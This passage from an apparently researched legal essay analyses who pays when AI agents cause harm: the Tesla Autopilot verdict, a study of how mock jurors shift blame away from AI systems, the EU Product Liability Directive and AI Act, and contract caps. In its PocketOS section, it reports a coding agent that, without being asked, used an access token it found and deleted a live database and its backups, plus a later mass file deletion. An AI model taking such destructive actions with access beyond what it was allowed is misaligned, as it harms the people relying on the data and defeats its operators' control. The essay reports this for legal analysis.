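| A driver 67 per cent at fault | Comparative fault that bars anyone mostly at fault | Nothing |

Most states have a cut-off like the one in the last row, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), and most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. So a maker may pay nothing in the typical case, even if a jury finds its product defective.

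After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. It argued that evidence about Musk's statements and missing crash data had inflamed the jury, whose $129 million figure was $20 million more than the plaintiffs had requested. It wanted that figure reduced to $69 million, which would have made its 33 per cent share about $23 million.

The largest dispute over money is how to calculate the cap on punitive damages. Tesla says that both Florida law and an agreement between the parties limit them to three times its own share of the compensation. That share is $42.57 million, so punitive damages would be capped at $127.7 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total (Michigan Public (2025) gave Tesla's figure as $172 million). The plaintiffs say the agreement refers to all the compensation, which is $129 million. The cap would then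 be $387 million, and the $200 million punitive award would stand.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups and Florida's attorney general have filed briefs supporting Tesla. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it next session, according to Electrek.

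### Told to watch, invited not to

McGee would probably have been solely responsible for this crash if the car had only had ordinary cruise control. If the car had needed no human driver, nobody would have shared the fault with Tesla. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, made this second point in a Bloomberg podcast, and Tesla attached the transcript to its motion. She argued that Tesla had used drivers as scapegoats and could no longer do so once its cars really drove themselves. Britain's statute on self-driving cars reaches a similar result.

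Autopilot falls between those two cases, and the driver's promise to supervise it counts against both the driver and Tesla. McGee had agreed to supervise the system and did not, while Tesla had given him that task and knew from 23 lockouts that he was doing it badly. Tesla's share of the fault therefore depended on evidence that the design and marketing weakened the human supervision the system relied on, not simply on how much of the driving the software did.

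A jury could divide fault the same way in the pharmacy's case. Suppose the AI agent asks a pharmacist to approve every changed dose, and he has approved the last 400 within two seconds each. He is careless, and so perhaps is the pharmacy if it gives him no time to read them. But if the builder can see those approval times and still advertises the product as "hands-free", a jury could reasonably blame the builder too. The builder could have slowed the approvals down or made the pharmacist type in the new dose. A builder that never sees how customers use its product would be harder to blame for ignoring misuse, which may discourage builders from monitoring it.

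One verdict does not establish a pattern. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to an earlier post from Marquette University Law School. Many other cases never reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a driver who died when his Model S hit a parked fire engine, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go forward.

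### Where jurors put the machine's share

The Florida jury divided fault between a person and a company. Jurors may also want to blame the software, which the law doesn't allow. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and gave each two of four short stories. The stories involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and deleted business files.

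Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. The study calls that company the "deployer", but it is closer to an agent builder, since the user puts the system to work. Participants then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. In a third round they learned how the law turns percentages into money, and a calculator showed the effect of each answer as they typed.

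In the first round, 36 per cent of participants assigned the AI system some fault in at least one story. They did this much more often when the company had helped cause the harm, as in the stories about the manuscript and the deleted files. Participants who believed AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame one.

Three participants gave identical first answers about the manuscript: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. In the second round they reallocated the AI system's 15 per cent differently. The last two columns show the result of applying their answers to a $100,000 loss under several liability.

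| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Victim can recover | Company's part of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first participant gave the AI system's whole share to the company. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third lowered the company's share and divided that reduction, along with the AI system's whole share, between the victim and the user. If the user has no money, the victim receives $55,000 under the first participant's verdict and $30,000 under the third's.

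Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. If the company should absorb the AI system's entire share, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73 per cent). If a proportional split is acceptable, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The lower figure is the better measure of bias against victims and users, because the higher one counts proportional splits like the second participant's as leakage. American courts often use the same proportional method when one wrongdoer cannot pay.

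### Verdicts near a liability cliff

Some rules create what the study calls a liability cliff, where one percentage point changes the payment enormously. Under the strict American form of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Other states bar recovery only when the victim's fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent. Under joint and several liability, a company with even 1 per cent of the fault can have to pay the whole award. A juror who wants to help a victim could adjust the percentages.

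Among participants who learned of a cliff, only 10 of 258 answers moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only of rules without a cliff. Nine of the ten moves helped the victim. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, and all four together raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side by about 4 percentage points.

None of the participants who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One raised the company's share of the fault from 10 per cent to exactly 51, the threshold for making it pay in full, assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story contained no such promise. Another lowered a victim's share from 50 per cent to 49 and gave the same reasons for both figures.

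Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could safely impose joint and several liability on careless suppliers and users of generative AI, because jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to reach a company with money. The evidence for this is thin. The results for a 51 per cent threshold are consistent with anything from no effect to a rise of nearly 15 points, and participants never learned whether the user could pay, the fact most likely to tempt a real juror. The rule would also not help victims when blame shifts only to them, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

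The study is weaker still as a guide to what real juries do. Its participants each read a paragraph of text and answered alone, whereas the Florida jurors heard witnesses and lawyers at trial and had to agree on a verdict. In the first round, participants could also blame the AI system. A real verdict form would not include that option, and seeing it may have suggested the idea. No comparison group answered the second question without first being told that the AI system could not be at fault, so some of the leakage may have occurred because people changed their answers when asked twice.

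The study also treats the company that supplies an AI system and the developer of its model as one party, so it cannot show how jurors would divide fault between them. Participants received no instruction about who should bear the AI system's share of the fault. When an employee is at fault, American law adds the employee's whole share to the employer's. Instructing jurors to do the same with software might prevent most of the leakage.

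## The European Union's Product Liability Directive and AI Act

A Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, so Tesla avoided paying that share of the victims' compensation. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, a company whose defective product injures a bystander owes the full amount, even if a third party was also careless. Only the bystander's own fault can reduce it. A developer also remains liable for software it can still update, which matters for AI agents because developers rarely stop updating them.

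The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It covers products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December). The 1985 rules still govern older products, including AI agents already on sale. A later update could bring an older product under the new rules, but probably only if it changed the product substantially enough to make it a new one.

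Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts, and three of them, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

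### Software and its manufacturers

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product, while the question is still open in the United States. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain its articles but do not bind courts by themselves, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or online, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. So the argument that won Perplexity its appeal, that the user's computer and not the company's servers did the work, would not help a developer here.

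The directive does not count information as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book. It is unclear how a court would treat an AI agent that only gave bad advice. An agent that deletes files or changes a patient's dose, however, has done more than supply information.

Under Article 8 of the Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective, so a model developer can be liable together with the agent builder. The developer has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect came from the builder's design or instructions, for example if the builder let the agent delete files without approval. If the builder used a free, open-source model released outside any commercial activity, only the builder is liable. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the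 injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

Article 8 does not mention companies that only use an AI agent. A deployer is liable under the directive only if it also takes on another role, such as selling the product under its own name or substantially modifying it. This is close to what supporters of developer liability want, but it does not result from the agent's autonomy, since the same rules apply to the developer of a simple spreadsheet program.

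### Defects and unexpected behaviour

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is the same for a flaw in the design and a flaw in one copy, so a European court does not have to decide which kind it is dealing with, though an American court may have to. Herbosch argues that American courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

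Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people can be expected to use it and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety. The directive addresses autonomy most directly in recital 32, under which a company that builds a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should be liable for any harm that results. Mukherjee and Chang fear that nobody will be responsible when a developer could not foresee what its AI agent would do. Under the recital, that lack of foresight is no excuse, at least for the kinds of harm the directive covers. The injured person still has to prove a defect, because even a safe product can behave unexpectedly.

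Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. The builder of the pharmacy's AI agent should therefore expect a tired pharmacist to approve doses without reading them. The builder also cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding warnings.

### Control after the sale

Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if the defect arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11(1)(c) of the Product Liability Directive keeps that defence, but Article 11(2) removes it where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that is "within the manufacturer's control".

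Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has that control if it supplies or modifies part of the product itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company, even if it never sends one. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not give consent merely by making it technically possible to connect another company's product.

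This kind of control is narrower than control over what an AI agent does. A developer that can send updates may not know that the agent is about to delete something, and may have no time to stop it. But the developer can correct the software before the next customer has the same problem. Responsibility depends on control here too, but only the power to change the product counts, and an agent's autonomy does not reduce that power.

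Developers may instead turn to Article 11(1)(e), which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew, and a manufacturer that keeps control of the product must keep up with that knowledge. A developer could hardly use this defence for a common failure such as deleting the wrong files, but it might work for a type of failure that no researcher had yet observed. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence, as Finland intends to, or exclude it for particular kinds of product.

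### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's servers. Under Article 9 of the Directive, she can ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The developer may have to compile new documents, such as a readable account of what its logs show.

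Article 10 requires the court to presume certain facts unless the developer disproves them. The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

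A further presumption, in Article 10(4), is particularly relevant to AI agents. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, she need only show that it is likely. Recital 48 gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She does not have to explain why the system is hard to understand. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted this condition in less demanding terms, which may conflict with the directive because member states generally cannot adopt stricter or looser rules.

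### A family's photographs

Suppose a family in Vilnius buys an AI agent in 2027 to run their home. It controls the heating, orders groceries and manages the drive where they store their files. Its developer trained the model, built the agent and sends an update every two weeks. One update changes how the agent recognises duplicate files. When the father asks it to free up space, it deletes eleven years of photographs and their only backup. A data-recovery firm charges €1,800 and restores about half of the photographs.

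The developer is liable for the €1,800. Article 6(1)(c) covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, and recital 20 includes the cost of restoring it. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when the family bought it, because the developer's own update caused the defect. The same would apply if the agent had learned the behaviour in the family's home, since recital 50 extends the manufacturer's responsibility to machine-learning algorithms within its control. A contract term limiting damages to the purchase price would not limit the family's claim, because Article 15 forbids such terms.

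Under Article 13(2), a court could reduce the award if the family had carelessly refused an update that would have prevented the loss, or perhaps if the father had approved a clear list of the files. If they could have downloaded the photographs again for free, they would usually have no material loss. Whether they can claim for the distress of losing the other half depends on Lithuanian law, because the directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to each state.

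If the mother also kept invoices from her freelance work on the drive, the directive does not cover those files. It excludes data used even partly for work, whereas it excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for work. She could therefore claim for a laptop she uses for both work and personal tasks, but not for a spreadsheet on it that she uses for both.

### A landlord retrains the model

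In another version, the family rents a flat from a company that supplies the agent to its tenants. The landlord licensed a copy, moved it to its own servers and cut off the developer's updates. It then broke the licence by retraining the model to keep storage costs down. The retrained model deletes anything that nobody has opened for a year, including the photographs.

The landlord is now liable as a manufacturer, because Article 8(2) applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service. EU product safety rules may set the threshold for a substantial modification. If they don't, Article 4(18) requires a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Teaching the model to delete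 unopened files would probably qualify. A light adjustment the developer had planned for would not, and recital 39 protects companies that make such minor changes.

The developer has a good defence, because the defect arose after the sale and outside its control, but it has to prove this. If the original product was already defective because it deleted backups without requiring confirmation, the developer is liable for that defect, and Article 13(1) prevents it from using the landlord's contribution to reduce what it pays.

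| Cause of the deletion | Developer | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's update | Liable | Not involved |
| Retraining without the developer's consent | Not liable, if it proves that the defect arose later | Liable |
| Retraining that the developer authorised | Liable | Not liable for the modification, though national fault law may apply |
| An original defect that the retraining did not affect | Liable | Not liable, if it proves this |
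| An original defect and unauthorised retraining together | Liable for the full €1,800 | Liable for the full €1,800 |

In the third row, the developer authorises the landlord's modification, so the modification is within the developer's control. Article 8(2) therefore does not make the landlord a manufacturer, and the developer loses the defence that the defect came later. The landlord could still count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the agent.

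The second row would be less certain if the landlord had left the updates on. The family could argue that the developer never lost control because it could still supply updates. The landlord might argue that its own retraining was within the developer's control. That argument seems wrong, because Article 8(2) would then hardly ever apply to connected software, but the wording of Article 4(5) leaves room for it, and no court has interpreted that wording yet.

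In the last row, Article 12 allows joint and several liability, and whichever company pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. Small software companies are an exception. If the developer had bought a file-sorting component from a firm with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover, and had agreed not to pass on any liability, the developer could not recover from that firm. The family could still sue the firm directly.

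### Losses left to national law

The hotel whose AI agent ordered too much linen could not claim under the directive. Only natural persons can, and recital 24 excludes financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. That exclusion would also have prevented Sebastian Heyneman from recovering what his AI agent's negotiations in Davos cost him. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability under the directive either, but the woman whom the recruiting agent left off its list could still seek compensation under data protection law.

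Article 2(4)(b) preserves other claims under national law, including those for breach of contract and negligence. These claims matter most to businesses and to anyone harmed by a deployer that did not modify its AI agent. A deployer might be negligent, for instance, if it gave the agent access to files it did not need. The outcome varies by country. French law generally allows claims for financial loss caused by another's fault, whereas German tort law allows them only in limited circumstances.

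The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make these claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused what the AI system did. Both businesses and consumers could have used these rules. The directive would not have made deployers strictly liable, so claimants would still have needed to prove fault, but the presumption would have helped them link that fault to what the AI system did, which is the hardest step when an AI agent is opaque.

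### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment software. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The recruiting agent would be a high-risk system, with the agent builder as provider and the employer as deployer. The Vilnius family would be neither provider nor deployer, and their home agent is probably not high-risk.

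Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, document the system, build in logs and the means for human oversight, and check that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Greater autonomy makes both companies' duties harder to perform but does not transfer any of them to the other company.

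Duties move only when someone changes the system or its use. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, so responsibility moves from developer to deployer. The Product Liability Directive is less favourable to the original developer, which must prove a defence to escape liability.

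*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how ordinary changes to an AI system could make the company using it a provider. In one example, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department adds attendance records and analysis of candidates' videos, and starts using the system to decide on promotions as well. This is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer a provider. The outcome is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system from time to time on the past twelve months' applications, or uses the vendor's own settings to lower the score needed for the shortlist. Much depends on which changes the vendor anticipated in its original assessment. *Recital 128* of the AI Act similarly exempts continuing learning that the provider planned and assessed in advance.

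A company can also become a provider without changing the software. In another of CERRE's examples, a company becomes a provider when it uses a general-purpose AI system to build a tool that ranks CVs, because this changes the system's purpose. It is unclear whether the same applies if its HR staff only use a general assistant to summarise CVs. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

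AI agents make Article 25 harder to apply. Suppose a company connects a general-purpose agent to its internal systems and asks it to reduce staff turnover, and the agent starts scoring employees for promotion, a purpose nobody chose. CERRE concludes that Article 25 does not suit systems whose effective purpose "emerges from their own autonomous behaviour", and asks for guidance on who should be responsible. The article refers to a party that modifies the intended purpose. One could argue that the company did this by giving the agent such a broad goal and access to staff records, but that is a stretch if it never considered promotions. If the company did not become the provider, the original developer would not automatically have a high-risk provider's duties either, because it never intended the agent for that use. This is a real responsibility gap of the kind Mukherjee and Chang describe,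 though in regulation rather than compensation.

The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model an agent runs on. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that a company that materially modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version, but its duties cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a modification counts as material if it takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The landlord in Vilnius would fall far below that threshold, even though it would be liable as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive.

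### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

Few of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of their providers and deployers, including Articles 25 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and establishing national authorities. Systems on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. The rules for general-purpose models remain in force.

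The Omnibus also strengthened the original provider's duties to a company that takes over its role. The original provider must give that company adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and how the system fails, and allow access for testing. A provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and tools must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and help the provider needs. Companies that breach these duties will face fines.

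The AI Act does not compensate people harmed by a breach. When the EU's AI Office fines a company, the money goes into the EU budget, and a job applicant harmed by the same breach has to bring a claim under another law. A breach can still help an injured person prove her case. If a medical AI system lacks the logs that the AI Act requires, and that requirement was meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered, a court must presume under the Product Liability Directive that the system was defective. The directive does not help the job applicant in this way, because discrimination is not a type of damage it covers. She might use the breach as evidence of carelessness in a claim under national law, but its weight will depend on the country.

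## The PocketOS database deletion: how contracts move the loss

The EU's product liability rules let a family claim compensation if its AI agent deletes its photographs, but they don't cover a company's loss of business data. The company has to rely on negligence law and the contracts it has accepted, which together often leave the deployer with the loss. PocketOS, a small software company, faced this problem in April 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted its main database.

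### Nine seconds on a Friday

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, an AI agent from the coding company Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes. The agent ran into a login problem and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

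To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The volume held live customer data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so a single command removed both in nine seconds.

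The newest backup PocketOS could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. In the end, PocketOS lost mostly time and goodwill. Crane wrote that the company had contacted lawyers, but there is no public report of a lawsuit.

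When Crane asked the agent why it did this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its own safety rules. Crane calls this a confession. A court should probably give it little weight, because a model's later explanation is generated text that may not reflect what caused the action. The rule the agent quoted also covered only destructive commands in *git*, a tool for managing versions of code. Cursor could argue that deleting a storage volume did not break that rule, but PocketOS could then ask why Cursor had no rule about databases.

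### What each company could have prevented

Railway had the simplest remedy. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that deletions made through its website took effect only after 48 hours, while those requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway added the delay for programs within days. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, but PocketOS could still use the website's delay, which already existed in April, to show that the precaution was practical.

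Cursor, which built the agent, could have programmed its software to block destructive commands or require a person's approval for them. Crane complains that Cursor relied on written instructions, which a model may not follow, while advertising guardrails that "can stop" such commands. He also says that a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite being told not to run anything. If he is right, Cursor would have difficulty arguing that the PocketOS deletion was unforeseeable.

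Anthropic, the model developer, might have been able to train the model to ask before doing anything irreversible, or not to use passwords it found by chance. Proving that Anthropic was careless would be harder, because one bad action is little evidence of how often the model behaves this way or whether better training would have prevented it.

PocketOS itself had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that online opinion went against Crane. The criticism about backups is strong, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab answered that narrower ones existed, but admitted that the setup process did not make this obvious. The criticism about the token is weaker,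 because most of the narrower tokens he lists limit which projects a program can reach, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have let the agent delete the live data.

### The terms of service

Crane doesn't say in the post which of Cursor's two standard contracts PocketOS had. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a customer who turns on the feature that runs the AI agent's code without anyone confirming it accepts all the risks, including data loss, and is "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature". *Auto-Code Execution Risk Assumption*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows that the clause was there on 30 April 2026, six days after the deletion. ConductAtlas dates the terms then in force to 13 January.

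This is the opposite of what Interface proposes, because a customer who allows the AI agent more autonomy takes on more of the risk.

Crane does not mention whether PocketOS had switched the feature on. If it had, the clause plainly applies. If it hadn't, perhaps somebody at PocketOS approved the command, which would be the company's own mistake. Or the agent may have run the command without waiting for approval, which would give PocketOS its best claim against Cursor, because PocketOS never agreed to take that risk.

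Even a strong claim against Cursor might not recover much. Cursor's terms, as posted online in September 2026, provide the product "as is", exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and goodwill, and limit Cursor's total liability to the customer's last six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. The cap may have been different in April. Because Railway recovered the data, much of PocketOS's remaining loss was the kind these terms exclude.

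Cursor's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for businesses, gives customers somewhat more protection. Cursor promises that the product will work substantially as its documentation describes, and caps its liability at twelve months' fees. But the agreement has the same clause on automatic execution, makes the customer responsible for backups, and excludes liability for lost data. If Cursor is grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless, the cap no longer applies but the exclusion still does. On the wording alone, Cursor would owe nothing for lost data even then, though some courts would refuse to enforce that.

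Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account," as do OpenAI's *Business terms*. (A version of Anthropic's terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms*.) Anthropic's customer must also decide whether the model's output suits its purpose and whether a human should review it before use. That makes sense for a report or a draft email, but an AI agent's output may be a command that runs at once, so the customer can review it only by giving up some of the agent's autonomy. Anthropic excludes indirect losses, including lost data, and caps its liability at twelve months' fees, even for negligence and strict product liability.

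Anthropic's customer in this case was probably Cursor, not PocketOS. If so, Anthropic's cap would limit what Cursor could recover from Anthropic but would not bind PocketOS.

Some AI companies also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's liability to someone else. Anthropic's applies only to claims that the customer's use of the service or its output infringes intellectual property, and the one in Cursor's business contract is just as narrow. Neither would cover a customer's liability to a rental firm whose bookings an AI agent had deleted. Cursor's ordinary terms don't indemnify customers, but require them to indemnify Cursor if they misuse the product or breach the terms and a claim results.

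Railway's contracts also favour the provider. Under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, dated 29 January 2026, the customer must make its own backups and is liable for all uses of the access Railway gives it. PocketOS may instead have been on the ordinary terms. These also cap damages, according to the company's summary of Railway's *Terms of Service*.

### The economic loss rule

If PocketOS had no contract with Anthropic, no contractual cap would limit a negligence claim against Anthropic. But negligence law seldom compensates purely economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. Suppose a road crew carelessly cuts the power cable to a factory. The factory can usually recover the cost of a machine that the power cut ruins, but not the profit on orders it loses while the power is off.

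Courts worry that one careless act could otherwise lead to an almost unlimited number of claims, since a cut cable may cost every business in the district money. They also prefer to leave financial risks to the parties' contract where there is one, as with the hotel's linen. One exception is negligent misrepresentation, which was Jake Moffatt's claim over his Air Canada tickets and often allows recovery for purely financial losses like his. PocketOS might bring the same kind of claim if it had relied on a false statement by Cursor about its guardrails, though Cursor's cap covers such claims too.

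PocketOS's best answer to the rule is that its data was property and the agent damaged it. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data counts as physical damage. PocketOS would also have to explain how a temporary deletion damaged its property.

Suppose PocketOS overcame that obstacle and proved a loss of $60,000. All figures in this example are invented. A court finds Cursor 40 per cent at fault, Railway 30 per cent and PocketOS 30 per cent, and each company is liable only for its own share. PocketOS had been paying Cursor $200 a month and Railway $100, and both contracts cap liability at six months' fees.

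| Company | Share of fault | Bears without the contracts | Bears with the caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 40% | $24,000 | $1,200 |
| Railway | 30% | $18,000 | $600 |
| PocketOS | 30% | $18,000 | $58,200 |

Because of the caps, PocketOS bears $40,200 in losses that negligence law would have put on the other two companies. The caps apply regardless of who was at fault or how autonomous the agent was, so California's law against blaming an AI system's autonomy would leave them in place.

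### People who never accepted the terms

A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, so they could sue it for breach, subject to any limits in its terms. They had no contract with Cursor, so Cursor's cap does not apply to them. But the cap's absence would rarely help them, because their losses were also purely economic.

An outsider with a physical injury would be in a much stronger position. Suppose PocketOS's database also recorded which cars had faulty brakes. After the deletion, a rental firm gives one of those cars to a woman who crashes it and suffers $500,000 in losses. She could sue Cursor for negligence, and perhaps for a defective product. She would still have to prove her case, but Cursor could not use the terms PocketOS accepted to limit her compensation to $1,200.

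If she won, Cursor might try to make PocketOS reimburse it. The terms require customers who use automatic execution to have appropriate safeguards, and Cursor could argue that PocketOS breached them and so owes it an indemnity. The contract could therefore return the cost to the deployer even though it does not bind the victim. She would keep her money, and Cursor would bear the risk that PocketOS could not pay.

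Cursor's choice of Texas law may make this difficult. On 13 August 2026 it replaced arbitration with lawsuits in two Texas counties, as ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows, and the new terms are written to cover disputes over earlier events. In Texas, a company can make another pay for the first company's negligence only if the contract states this expressly and conspicuously. Cursor's indemnity clause doesn't mention Cursor's negligence, so it probably wouldn't cover it. The clause on automatic execution may have the same weakness.

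### Whether the deployer should bear the loss

The best argument for these contracts is that the deployer knows its own systems. PocketOS could find out where its backups were and what a lost day of bookings would cost. Cursor cannot easily tell whether a folder contains a student's homework or the records of dozens of car rental firms, and it charges both customers similar prices. If it had to cover every customer's worst loss, it would have to charge the student more or refuse the riskier customers. A separate backup is cheap by comparison, and the deployer is best placed to make one.

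This argument is much weaker for the agent's own behaviour. A small company cannot run an AI agent thousands of times to find out how often it searches for passwords or deletes things without permission. The builder can, and it also hears about failures from many customers. Crane had bought an expensive model and written safety rules for his project, and he told Leib, "I thought we were protected." *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a later case in which an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

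Small customers can't bargain for better terms either. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor added wording in June 2025 under which users bear all the risks of the AI's suggestions. A customer who disliked this could only stop using the product, and might not find better terms elsewhere. Larger companies can negotiate. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners, and that its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership.

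Courts can correct some of this imbalance. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes, and other limits on negligence liability must be reasonable. American courts more often enforce liability caps between businesses, even when one is small and had to accept standard terms.

A fairer contract would separate the risks that Cursor's clause combines. PocketOS should bear the loss that comes from having no independent backup, and Cursor should be responsible for an approval step that fails or a guardrail that does not work as advertised. In its business contract, Cursor comes close to this by promising that the product will match its documentation, but the contract excludes lost data, so the promise is nearly worthless to a customer whose database an AI agent has deleted.

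## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: vicarious liability when nobody gave the order

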